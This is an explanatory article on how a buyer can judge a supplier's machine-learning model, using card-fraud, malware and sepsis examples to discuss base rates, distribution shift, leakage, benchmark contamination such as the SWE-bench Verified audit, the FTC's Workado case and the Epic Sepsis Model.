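# Evaluating Machine-Learning Models Bought from a Supplier When Data Change and Adversaries Adapt

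## What the buyer of a model can and cannot see

Many organisations buy predictive models from outside suppliers. A predictive model is a program that takes a description of a case, such as a card payment, a computer file or a patient's test results, and estimates something not yet known about it, such as whether the payment is fraudulent, the file malicious or the patient septic. The supplier builds the model from past cases with known outcomes and sells or licenses it with a figure for how well it performs. The buyer usually gets this figure without the cases used to calculate it. Evaluating a bought model means working out how well it will perform on the buyer's own cases. Most of these lie in the future, and some will come from people trying to evade the model.

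Suppose a bank wants to buy a new model to detect card fraud. A supplier reports that its model has 90% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, but it will not share the transactions it used to train the model. The bank has to decide whether to run every customer's payments through the model.

### From past payments to a decision

Card fraud suits this kind of model because there is so much data. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Machine learning for credit card fraud detection* describes the task as finding rare frauds among millions of daily transactions, too many for a human specialist to find the patterns in. The supplier starts with records of past payments. Each record has inputs (the amount, the time, the merchant, the country, how the purchase compares with the cardholder's recent ones) and a label, fraudulent or genuine, which typically comes from a later complaint or investigation. A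 training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the labels well. The trained model is a formula that gives any new payment a score, say between 0 and 1, with higher scores for likelier fraud.

The model gives each payment a score, and the bank blocks or reviews every payment that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more fraud but also stops more honest customers. So "90% recall at a 1% false-positive rate" describes the model at one threshold, and the supplier could have quoted a different pair of numbers for the same model. If the supplier tried several thresholds on the test data and kept the best, the quoted figures overstate the model's performance. To avoid this, Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, plan to set their malware detector's threshold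 on a separate validation slice, at the point where the detector catches 95% of malicious files, and keep it fixed afterwards.

The supplier's figure is normally a held-out accuracy, meaning performance on examples that the supplier kept out of training. ("Accuracy" here loosely includes recall and the other measures below.) Keeping examples back is necessary because a flexible model can partly memorise its training cases and look excellent on them. But the held-out examples normally come from the same banks as the training examples, and often from the same months. FICO, a large supplier of fraud models, provides an example in an older announcement. The Payments Association's *FICO Machine Learning Algorithms Improve Card-Not-Present Fraud Detection by 30%* describes a pool of anonymised transaction details from 9,000 financial institutions, on which FICO's data scientists test new models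 before release. The pool is large, but both the pool and the test are the supplier's, and a given buyer's customers may make up a tiny part of the data or none of it.

### What 90% and 1% mean in counts

To see what the bank would get, it helps to start from a realistic amount of fraud. The EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, puts the number of fraudulent card payments in 2024 at about 17.06 million out of 111.05 billion, or 0.015%, for cards from the European Economic Area. At that rate two million payments contain 300 frauds. If the supplier's figures hold exactly, the bank's results look like this:

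| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Genuine | 19,997 | 1,979,703 | 1,999,700 |
| Total | 20,267 | 1,979,733 | 2,000,000 |

Four measures come straight out of the table:

- The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly positive, here fraudulent: 300 of 2,000,000, or 0.015%.
- Recall is the share of the positives that the model catches: 270 of 300, or 90%. Suppliers also call it the detection rate or the true-positive rate.
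- The false-positive rate is the share of the negatives that the model wrongly flags: 19,997 of 1,999,700, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive: 270 of 20,267, or about 1.3%.

The bank's staff would therefore handle about 74 genuine payments for every fraud they stopped. The supplier's claim is true, but the bank cannot calculate precision from it alone, because precision also depends on the base rate of fraud. The share of correct decisions is even less useful, because the model in the table gets 99.0% of payments right, while a program that never flagged anything would get 99.985%.

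Real claims often leave out more than the invented one does. Stripe, a payments company, announced in 2025 that a new model trained on tens of billions of transactions had raised its detection rate for card-testing attacks on large businesses by 64%. In these attacks, criminals make trial payments to find out which stolen cards still work. Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model* gives the same result in absolute terms, as a rise from 59% to 97%. The detection rate alone isn't enough to judge the model, because a rule that flagged every payment would detect 100% of attacks. The rise is a big improvement if the false-positive rate stayed level, but Stripe's announcement doesn't give that rate.

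### Three ways the data can change

Each payment has inputs x and a correct label y, which is 1 for fraud and 0 for genuine. The joint distribution P(x, y) describes how often each combination of inputs and label occurs. If s(x) is the model's score and t is the threshold, recall is P(s(x) > t | y = 1), the probability that a fraudulent payment scores above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is P(s(x) > t | y = 0). The supplier estimated both rates under its own P(x, y), but the bank cares about the P(x, y) of its own customers next year. Any difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift.

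There are two equivalent ways to split the joint distribution, which *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) uses to sort the kinds of shift:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the mix of inputs, while P(y | x) stays the same. In the EBA and ECB data, remote payments, mostly online, grew from 22% to 28% of the value of European card payments between early 2022 and late 2024. This is covariate shift if each kind of remote purchase stayed as likely to be fraudulent as before. The model may still do worse, because more of the payments it scores are now of kinds that were rare in its training data.

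Label shift is a change in the base rate P(y) while P(x | y), the distribution of payments within each class, stays the same. In 2024, fraud made up 0.034% of card payments in France and 0.004% in Poland. Suppose that fraudulent payments look the same in both countries, and that genuine ones do too. A supplier that trained its model in Poland could then sell it in France with the same recall and false-positive rate, because each is measured within a single class. But the same score would mean a higher chance of fraud in France. By Bayes' rule, the odds of fraud for any given payment would be about 8.5 times as high there, so a payment with a 10% chance of being fraudulent in Poland would have about a 49% chance in France.

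Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between the inputs and the correct label. Suppose a burst of small payments to a foreign merchant has nearly always meant card testing, and then a popular travel app starts to bill its customers that way. The same inputs now usually come from a genuine customer. In lending, *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy. Label shift also alters P(y | x), as the French and Polish numbers show, so this definition doesn't separate it from concept drift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* separates them by reserving "concept drift" for cases where P(y | x) and P(x | y) both change.

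"Drift" has several meanings, so a buyer should ask which one a supplier intends. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) divides concept drift in the broad sense into a "real" form, in which P(y | x) changes, and a "virtual" form, in which it does not. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019), a study of Belgian card payments, introduces changing purchase behaviour as "dataset shift or concept drift". The narrow sense, which covers only changes in P(y | x), is more useful because it distinguishes concept drift from covariate shift. Under covariate shift, the supplier's old labels would still be right for identical payments today, whereas after concept drift a model trained on them would learn some wrong answers.

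The three names for shift are closer to assumptions than to diagnoses. In the European figures, fraud affects 0.068% of remote card payments and 0.003% of in-person ones, and remote payments are about 18% of the total number. If that share rose to 30% and both rates stayed the same, overall fraud would rise by about half, from roughly 0.015% to 0.022%. A bank that tracked only its overall fraud rate might call this label shift, although only the mix of payments had changed. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift, because a pure covariate shift could produce any new mix of inputs that a changed base rate could. Often neither assumption is true. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) attributes the popularity of both to intuitive appeal and ease of computation, notes the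 criticism that they are insufficient for common tasks, and develops a broader kind of shift that covers both.

Knowing whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs helps a little in choosing which kind of shift to assume. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes covariate shift as the natural assumption when the inputs cause the label. Card fraud mostly runs the other way, because the theft of a card leads to the unusual purchases. That would favour label shift, but label shift assumes that fraudulent purchases keep following the same pattern, and thieves can change what they buy.

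### Drift and adversaries

An adaptive adversary is a person or group that changes its behaviour in response to the bank's model so that the model will misclassify it. Shoppers who move online and apps that change their billing are not adaptive adversaries, because they are not trying to affect the model.

Payment fraudsters have long responded this way to defences in general. According to Which?'s *Card fraud in 2026*, criminals quickly turned to using stolen card details remotely after the UK introduced Chip and PIN in 2006, and such cases reached a record 3.2 million in 2025. The same article describes scammers who rotate between merchant accounts to stay below the thresholds that might get them banned. In Europe, the EBA (2025) found that strong customer authentication (the extra login or code at payment) still works against the frauds that were dominant when the rules came in, but that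 tricking payers into sending the money is becoming more common. Such manipulation rose from 55% of fraudulent credit transfers by number in 2023 to 71% in 2024. AI seems to be speeding this up. Visa's review of threats from January to June 2026, as reported in Nairametrics' *Visa Report* (2026), found criminals using AI to test payment controls, among other things, but did not find entirely new categories of fraud. Visa sells fraud defences, so its account warrants some caution.

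An adversary's move can look like any of the three shifts in the notation above, but it also makes the future P(x, y) depend on which model the bank installs. Records from before the installation cannot contain the reaction to it, however many there are. The number of misses can also grow. In the table, the model lets 30 frauds through. If the fraudsters work out what those 30 had in common, they can send thousands more like them, and recall collapses even though neither the model nor the honest customers have changed. Testing on later data measures how well a model handles drift, but it may not show how well the model handles adversaries. Alharbi and Syed keep the two problems apart in their malware work. They plan to test the detector on later files than it was trained on, and they list deliberate manipulation as a limitation that they do not evaluate.

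### How much access the buyer gets

How much of this the bank can check for itself depends on what the supplier hands over. Roughly, there are four levels.

| What the bank gets | What it can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only: it sends payments to the supplier's service and reads the scores | Measure recall and false-positive rate on its own labelled payments | Weights, training data, and any change of version behind the service |
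| A sealed copy to run | The same, on a fixed version and without showing the supplier the test payments | Weights and training data |
| The weights | Also study the internals, retrain the model, and search efficiently for inputs that fool it | Training data |
| The training data and development records | Check whose payments they are, how old, who labelled them, and whether the bank's test cases are among them | How next year's payments will differ |

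*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard vocabulary. Black-box access lets an auditor submit inputs and analyse outputs. Grey-box access adds some limited internal information, and white-box access gives full access to the system, including its weights. A separate category, "outside-the-box" access, covers training data, documentation, source code and the developer's own test results. Under this scheme, an auditor can run a test set with black-box access alone but needs outside-the-box access to examine the data, even if they have the weights.

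As their title suggests, they think black-box testing is too weak. Testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, ordinary test sets miss rare failures, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Their main concern is audits of advanced AI systems for many kinds of harm. But a bank needs only queries and labels to measure two error rates on its own payments. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system.

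Papers define the access labels differently, which matters when the labels are used in a contract. White-box access typically excludes the training data in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, whereas it includes them in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026). The typical grey-box party in the latter paper is an enterprise that deploys someone else's model and has the logs and the configuration, but not the weights or the training data. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) pairs each level of model access with a level of information, from minimal to comprehensive. A bank would do well to write down model access and information separately too.

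### Why suppliers keep the data back

A supplier's refusal to share training data is weak evidence that something is wrong with the data, because suppliers have ordinary reasons to refuse, most obviously privacy. A card history records someone's life in detail, and data-protection law restricts when a firm may pass it on. Confidentiality restricts even close research partners. Le Borgne and colleagues' Fraud Detection Handbook draws on a ten-year collaboration with the payments firm Worldline, but the chapter that uses Worldline's transactions, *Real-world data*, states that confidentiality prevents sharing them and that readers therefore cannot reproduce the results.

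The supplier also often has no right to share the data. FICO's *Falcon Intelligence Network* draws on data from more than 10,000 financial institutions. A supplier in that position presumably holds the records under agreements with each contributor, and some of them will be the buyer's competitors.

Trade secrecy also limits what the buyer can see. The supplier's most valuable asset may be a pool of labelled fraud cases that no rival has. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) accepts that vendors may keep code, data and methodology proprietary.

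If the supplier gave the bank every record and every weight, the bank would know far more about where the 90% came from. But those records would all describe past payments, and the bank is buying protection against fraud in future ones. To use the records to draw conclusions about future payments, the bank also needs an assumption, such as that the distribution will stay the same, that it will change only in some particular way, or that fraudsters will not find the gap. For any test, document or guarantee, the bank therefore has to ask which evidence supports a claim about future cases and what else must be true for it to do so.

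## What the supplier's accuracy figure shows

To quote 90% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, the supplier has to collect payments, label them, split them into training and test examples, train, tune and test a model, and decide what to report. An error at any of these steps can raise the figure without improving the model. Many of these errors are forms of leakage, which AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes roughly as evaluating a model on the data it trained on, or on similar data. These errors can be honest mistakes, and they are easy to miss. The same post mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that had over 600 citations before anyone found the leakage in it.

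### How the figure is made

An accuracy figure can mislead because of where the cases come from. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, looked at AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million Android apps. About 80% of all its apps come from Google Play, but among apps that at least ten virus scanners flag, about 70% come from Chinese app markets. A developer who samples from it carelessly gets harmless apps mostly from Google Play and malicious apps mostly from Chinese markets.

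To test how much the source of the apps affects detection, researchers trained two kinds of detector on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese markets. They then replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 from Google Play and retrained the detectors. Recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6% for one detector and from 88.3% to 73.4% for the other. The web address play.google.com was one of the five features that most strongly marked an app as harmless, so detection had partly depended on which store an app came from.

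Virus scanners often give different verdicts on the same file, and a supplier may drop such files from its test data to keep the labels clean. These files are probably harder to classify than average, so dropping them makes the test easier than the work the model will do in use. Arp and colleagues say that uncertain cases have to stay in the test data.

Training and test examples should be separate, but duplicates can end up in both sets. Suppose a gang makes the same small payment to the same merchant with 40 stolen cards. A random split might put 32 of these payments in training and 8 in the test, and the model will catch the 8 because it was trained on nearly identical ones. A random split also lets the model train on payments made after the ones in the test. Even a careful split fails to keep the test data separate if the supplier has already used the whole dataset to calculate something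 the model relies on, such as how rare each word is. Arp and colleagues call this a common mistake.

During training, the model may learn to rely on a feature that reveals the answer. For example, a payment record might have a field for "card replaced", which the bank fills in only after the customer reports fraud. This field predicts fraud almost perfectly in historical records, but it is still blank when a live payment arrives, so the model cannot use it.

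If the supplier uses the test data to choose a threshold, a setting or a set of features, the test set becomes part of training, which inflates the accuracy figure. The supplier should make these choices using separate validation data.

A supplier can report only its best version's result. Suppose it trains 20 versions of a model, each with a true recall of exactly 90%, and tests each on 300 frauds. Luck alone will typically move a version's measured recall by about 1.7 percentage points. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will show a recall of about 93%, but its recall on new frauds will be about 90%. The gain is smaller if the versions tend to miss the same frauds. A buyer who hears only about the best version can't correct for this, because the correction depends on how many versions there were. The supplier can also choose a flattering measure. In the Android experiment,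 the first detector's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, while its recall dropped by almost 12 points.

### How common the errors are

Most counts of these errors come from academic research, where outsiders can read the papers, and the best-known counts are a few years old. Arp and colleagues looked for ten pitfalls in 30 papers published over the previous decade at the four leading computer-security conferences. Unrepresentative data was at least partly present in 90% of the papers. "Data snooping", their term for training with information that would not be available in practice, was at least partly present in 73%. Every paper had at least three of the ten pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 22% of the instances. Some of the pitfalls, such as ignoring attackers, have nothing to do with leakage, and the review doesn't show how much each paper's results were inflated. All 49 authors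 who replied to a survey agreed that their paper might suffer from at least one pitfall.

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) gathered surveys of this kind from many fields and found leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. The count in their preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), was 329 papers and included the 30 security papers, so their study and the security study are not independent. By May 2024, Princeton University's running list of such cases included 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals grow as more people look for errors, and they don't give the share of all papers that contain errors.

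In a smaller study in the preprint, Kapoor and Narayanan tried to reproduce papers which claimed that complex models predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a simple and decades-old method. Every such claim failed because of leakage, and none of the errors could be seen by reading the papers. If expert readers can't see leakage in a published paper, a bank is unlikely to see it in a supplier's validation summary, which usually gives less detail.

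### What an honest test proves

Suppose the supplier avoided these problems by freezing the model and then testing it once on cases that had not influenced it, and the model caught 270 of 300 frauds. The measured recall of 90% is an estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 86% to 93%. If the test were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The false-positive rate is estimated much more precisely, with an interval from about 0.99% to 1.01%, because the test included almost two million genuine payments.

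The number of frauds therefore limits what the test can show about recall, however many payments the supplier advertises. Halving the width of the recall interval would take four times as many frauds, or 1,200, which at the European base rate means about eight million payments. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If one gang committed 50 of the 300 frauds using one method, the test provides less information about recall than 300 independent frauds would.

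*Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) gives the general rule in its first theorem, which covers any score that is an average over cases and lies between 0 and 1, such as an error rate. Estimating the score to within α, with at most a probability δ of failing, requires a fresh test set whose number of cases is proportional to ln(1/δ)/α². That number doesn't depend on how complicated the model is or how the supplier trained it.

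The test result applies only to new draws from the same distribution. If the 300 frauds came from British and German banks in 2025, the interval applies to other frauds at those banks in that period. It does not apply to frauds at a Portuguese bank in 2027, or to frauds by people who have studied the model. Talwar also assumes a fixed distribution throughout, and says that his theory does not address natural shifts or deliberate attacks.

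### When the model may have seen the test

The guarantee also depends on the test cases being fresh, which the buyer may have no way to check. A supplier may have trained on a public test set without noticing. If a bank contributes records to a shared fraud pool, its own past payments may have helped train the model it now wants to test. Talwar asks what an evaluator can still learn in this situation.

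He sets the problem up as a game. Someone draws n labelled cases from the distribution of interest and gives them to both the supplier and the evaluator. The supplier builds any model it likes, using those cases and anything else it has. The evaluator sees the cases, their labels and the model's outputs on them, and has to estimate the model's score on the whole distribution. The estimate must be accurate whatever model the supplier has built, including one designed to mislead.

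Whether the evaluator can succeed depends on how often inputs repeat. For each number k, let a_k be the probability that a new case falls outside the k most common inputs. A distribution is *amenable* if a_k falls towards zero as k grows. Words in ordinary writing are a good example. In a collection of Reddit posts that Talwar cites, the 1,000 most common words account for nearly three quarters of all word occurrences, the top 10,000 for nearly 93% and the top 100,000 for nearly 99%, so a_k falls from a little over 0.25 to about 0.01. The uniform distribution on the numbers between 0 and 1 is not amenable, because any finite list of those numbers has probability zero and a_k therefore stays at 1.

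If a short list of inputs covers nearly everything the model will be asked, it does no harm that the model has seen them. Talwar gives the example of a transit agency's chatbot. Many users will ask how much a monthly pass costs, and a chatbot that has memorised the right answer will give it to the next user too. His evaluator therefore records the model's outputs on one batch of cases, scores a second batch from that record, and counts every input missing from the record as an error. The evaluator can also measure from the data how much the inputs repeat, so it can give a valid upper limit on the error rate even when they repeat little.

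The price is a much larger sample. With a fresh test set, the number of cases grows as 1/α², but with an exposed one it grows roughly as k/α². Take 1,000 common inputs that cover everything, two possible labels, and an error of at most three percentage points with 90% confidence. Talwar's formula asks for about 15 million cases, while a standard bound for a fresh test set asks for fewer than 2,000. (His formula gives a number that is certainly enough, and fewer might do.)

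If inputs rarely repeat, an evaluator who sees only a model's outputs on the test set can't tell how well it will work in use. One model could be just a list of the 300 frauds in the test set, flagging a payment only if it is on the list. It would have 100% recall and no false positives in the test, but it would catch nothing in use, because no new fraud exactly matches an old one. A second model could recognise every fraud and give the same outputs on the test set, so the evaluator would have to give both models the same estimate of recall in use. Because their true recalls are 0% and 100%, that estimate would be wrong by at least 50 percentage points for one of them.

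Talwar's proof generalises this. If the test inputs cover a share q of future cases, two models can agree on the whole test and still differ by as much as 1 − q in their true error rates. In that case, the estimate for one of them is off by at least (1 − q)/2, which is a tolerable 2.5 percentage points at 95% coverage but 49.5 at 1%. Except in trivial cases, choosing a different score does not solve the problem, and outputs on exposed cases allow accurate evaluation only when the distribution is amenable.

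Card payments look like a bad case because the combination of amount, time, merchant and customer history almost never repeats exactly. Talwar suggests that some real distributions become amenable once similar inputs are grouped, as when photographs of dogs are grouped by breed. Grouping helps only if the model treats the members of a group alike, which a model that has memorised particular cases doesn't do.

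Very few suppliers would sell a list of old frauds as a model, and Talwar calls the supplier in his proof very adversarial. A model trained in the ordinary way usually learns something that applies to new cases. The theorem allows for most contaminated scores being roughly right, but it implies that the buyer can't identify those scores from outputs on exposed test cases.

### What fresh unlabelled queries add

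New inputs are often easy to collect but hard to label. Talwar therefore lets the evaluator draw new inputs without labels and query the model on these and on other inputs the evaluator chooses. This helps only if the evaluator knows something about the rule that produces the correct labels and has enough labelled cases to identify it. The labelled cases can be old ones that the supplier has already seen.

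The method uses a self-corrector, which works out the answer for one input from the model's answers on others. Suppose each input is a string of bits, and the correct label is 1 if the number of 1s in certain fixed positions is odd and 0 if it is even. To check a test input x whose label the supplier may have memorised, the evaluator chooses a random string r and flips the bits of x wherever r has a 1 to get x′. For any rule of this kind, the label of x is 1 exactly when the labels of r and x′ differ, so the evaluator can infer the label of x from the model's answers on r and x′. Both strings look like ordinary random inputs, so having memorised x doesn't help. If the model follows the wrong rule everywhere except on the test cases, the inferred label will often differ from the known one.

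Nobody knows of such a rule for card fraud. Talwar points to a loosely related method in language-model testing, where evaluators shuffle the options of multiple-choice questions and scores often drop. For a bank, unlabelled queries will not replace fresh labels. Payments made after the supplier froze the model are the simplest source of fresh cases, because they can't have been in its training data.

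### Contamination in practice

The clearest examples of contaminated tests come from large language models, the general text systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Developers train them on much of the public internet, so a test published online can end up in the training data. In an early controlled comparison, which appeared in 2024, researchers compared models' scores on GSM8K, a public set of grade-school maths problems, with their scores on GSM1k, a new set built to match it. Talwar counts this among the compelling evidence that scores on the public problems don't accurately measure performance on new ones, although scores on the two sets still correlate.

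The 2026 evidence is more direct. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a bug description and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, and developers widely used it to compare models. In February 2026, OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that the top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and asked whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

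OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in a coding benchmark, choosing ones that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had serious flaws. For instance, some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions. If nobody could pass those 82 problems without inside knowledge, the highest honest score on the benchmark would be about 84%.

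OpenAI also looked for signs that models had such knowledge. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the problem description. GPT-5.2 also solved a problem whose tests required an option that the description did not explicitly specify, and its written reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced the option.

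The audit establishes that exposure occurred, but it doesn't measure how many points exposure added to any model's score. Leaked answers raise scores, while the other fault, bad tests, lowers them. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but it later estimated in another audit that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now rates the older benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

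Security suppliers face a milder version of the same problem. Arp and colleagues warn that as researchers become familiar with a public dataset, the methods they design begin to reflect its test data, even if no one copies the answers. They recommend also testing on more recent data.

### Rankings often survive

A supplier could reply, with good evidence, that a somewhat inflated score still shows which model is better. Talwar cites a 2019 study by Recht and colleagues in which image classifiers did noticeably worse on new photographs than on the familiar benchmark, but ranked in largely the same order. Some researchers go further and say that years of reusing the same image tests caused little overfitting, and that the classifiers did worse because the new photographs were slightly different.

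This is some comfort to a bank choosing between two models if both were tested on the same data, but usually they weren't. Each supplier reports results on its own data, and 92% on an easy set may be worse than 88% on a hard one. Exposure can also differ between models, and the more contaminated one may then rank higher. The bank also has to decide whether to install any model at all, which depends on absolute numbers. Even if the two models are ranked correctly, both may have higher false-positive rates than their suppliers promised. If the rate is 2% instead of the promised 1%, the bank will stop about 40,000 genuine payments in two million instead of the 20,000 it planned for.

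### The Workado case

An accuracy figure can mislead even when the test behind it was clean. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, brought a case against Workado, formerly called Content at Scale AI. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, mainly to marketers, students and other writers. It advertised 98.3% accuracy and said it had trained the detector on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

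According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado used a free model that students in Norway had made for an undergraduate thesis, and did no training of its own. The students had trained the model on abstracts of research papers, half written by humans and half by ChatGPT, and on no blog posts or Wikipedia entries. They tested it on data they had kept out of training and published the results, including the 98.3%, which was for academic text.

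On non-academic text, which was much closer to what Workado's customers submitted, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%. The model's recall, the share of AI-written texts it detected, was only 53.2% on this kind of text. An FTC press release mistakenly gives 53% as the accuracy on general-purpose content, but in the complaint it is the recall. The complaint calls the tool barely better than a coin toss only for someone checking whether it would detect AI-written text, and recall is the right measure for that person.

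If the complaint is right, Workado's fault was to advertise an accuracy figure for one distribution of text as if it applied to another, without testing the detector on its customers' kind of text, but nobody had tuned on the test set or hidden a bad run. The students had even published the less flattering results. A customer could have discovered the problem by asking what the test texts were, or by submitting a few dozen marketing texts of known origin.

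Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC approved the final order 3–0. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, dated 21 August 2025, will normally last for 20 years. It bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. The company must keep the test data and records of where they came from, how it prevented overlap between training and test data, and why the test data suit the expected use. It must also email its subscribers about the settlement.

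Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing as well. The FTC declined, saying the order already requires evidence for any claim. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) had described a duty to post a summary of that evidence online, but the final order's numbered provisions don't include one. Workado must show its records to the FTC on request, but a customer who wants to see them will have to ask the company.

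## How accuracy falls at a new site and over time

A different base rate is the mildest change that a bought model can meet. Suppose a supplier's 90% recall and 1% false-positive rate hold exactly at every buyer. Precision will still differ between buyers, because it depends on the base rate. If the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), the rule is:

odds that a flagged case is positive = (recall / false-positive rate) × odds that any case is positive

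This model's recall is 90 times its false-positive rate, so a flag multiplies the odds that a case is positive by 90. Where 10% of cases are positive, the odds rise from 1:9 to 10:1, and precision is about 91%. Where 0.2% are positive, the odds rise from 1:499 to 90:499, and precision is about 15%.

Because frauds are scarce, a supplier may find it convenient to build a test set in which one payment in ten is fraudulent. It can then truthfully report 91% precision to a bank that will see 15% from the same model if 0.2% of its payments are fraudulent, or about 1% at the European fraud rate. To reach 91% precision at the 0.2% rate, a model with the same recall would need a false-positive rate of about 0.018%, 55 times lower than this model's.

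A buyer can avoid this mistake by asking for recall and the false-positive rate separately and putting its own base rate into the formula. The result is correct under label shift, but other kinds of shift change recall and the false-positive rate themselves.

### How recall changes

A recall of 90% is an average over different kinds of fraud. Suppose that 80% of the frauds in the supplier's test are bursts of small card-testing payments, of which the model catches 97%, and 20% are single large purchases, of which it catches 62%, for an overall recall of 90%. At a bank whose customers make far more large purchases, such purchases might account for 60% of frauds. The model would then have an overall recall of only 76%, even if it caught the same share of each kind. This is an example of covariate shift. The false-positive rate can change in the same way if some kinds of honest payment look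 more suspicious than others.

Concept drift is harder to deal with. Suppose a year later a quarter of all frauds are small monthly charges that look just like subscription renewals. The supplier's training data contained many such payments, nearly all of them genuine, so the model flags only about 1% of these frauds. If it still catches 90% of the other frauds, its overall recall is 68%.

If the supplier reports recall for each kind of fraud, the bank can correct for its different mix of fraud by recalculating the average with its own proportions. It can't do this for the fraudulent renewals, because the supplier has no recall figure for them.

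### A bound on the error at a new site

There is a well-known inequality for how bad things can get, which Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010 in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Leaving out sampling error, it is:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here h is the model, ε_S(h) is its error rate on the supplier's distribution S, and ε_T(h) is its error rate on the buyer's distribution T. The other two terms depend on the family of models that h belongs to, such as all logistic regressions on a given set of inputs. Any two models in the family disagree at some rate on the supplier's cases and at some rate on the buyer's, and ½ d(S, T) is the largest difference between those two rates across all pairs. The term λ is the lowest sum of error rates on S and T that any single model in the family can achieve.

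The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the model that achieves λ.

1. Whenever h is wrong on one of the buyer's cases, either h* is wrong too or the two models disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on T.
2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½ d(S, T) higher than the rate at which they disagree on S.
3. When h and h* disagree on one of the supplier's cases, one of them is wrong, so they disagree on S at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

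Adding these up gives the bound, since ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) is λ.

The supplier reports the first term. Estimating the second requires inputs from both sides but no labels, so a bank and a supplier could do it together if they were willing to pool unlabelled payments. λ is small only if a single rule would work well in both places, so concept drift can make it large even when the inputs don't change. The bank cannot estimate λ without labelled cases of its own, and if it has enough of those, it can measure the model's error directly and doesn't need the bound. Neither is possible for next year's payments, because nobody has their labels yet.

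Rare positives cause another problem, because the bound applies to the overall error rate. In the first section's example, that rate is about 1%, while frauds make up 0.015% of payments. The model could miss every fraud and still meet a guarantee that the error will stay below 1.5%. The bank could apply the inequality to frauds alone, so that the error is the share of frauds missed. But d would then measure the difference between the supplier's frauds and the bank's, and the bank would have to know which of its payments are fraudulent. The inequality is best used as a list of what can go wrong. How far accuracy falls has to be measured, and some of the best-documented measurements come from hospitals.

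### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every few minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version, a logistic regression. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters.

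Epic's fact sheet put the model's performance at 76% to 83%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on the threshold or the base rate.

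In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the claim on past records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The records covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations (about 7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64).

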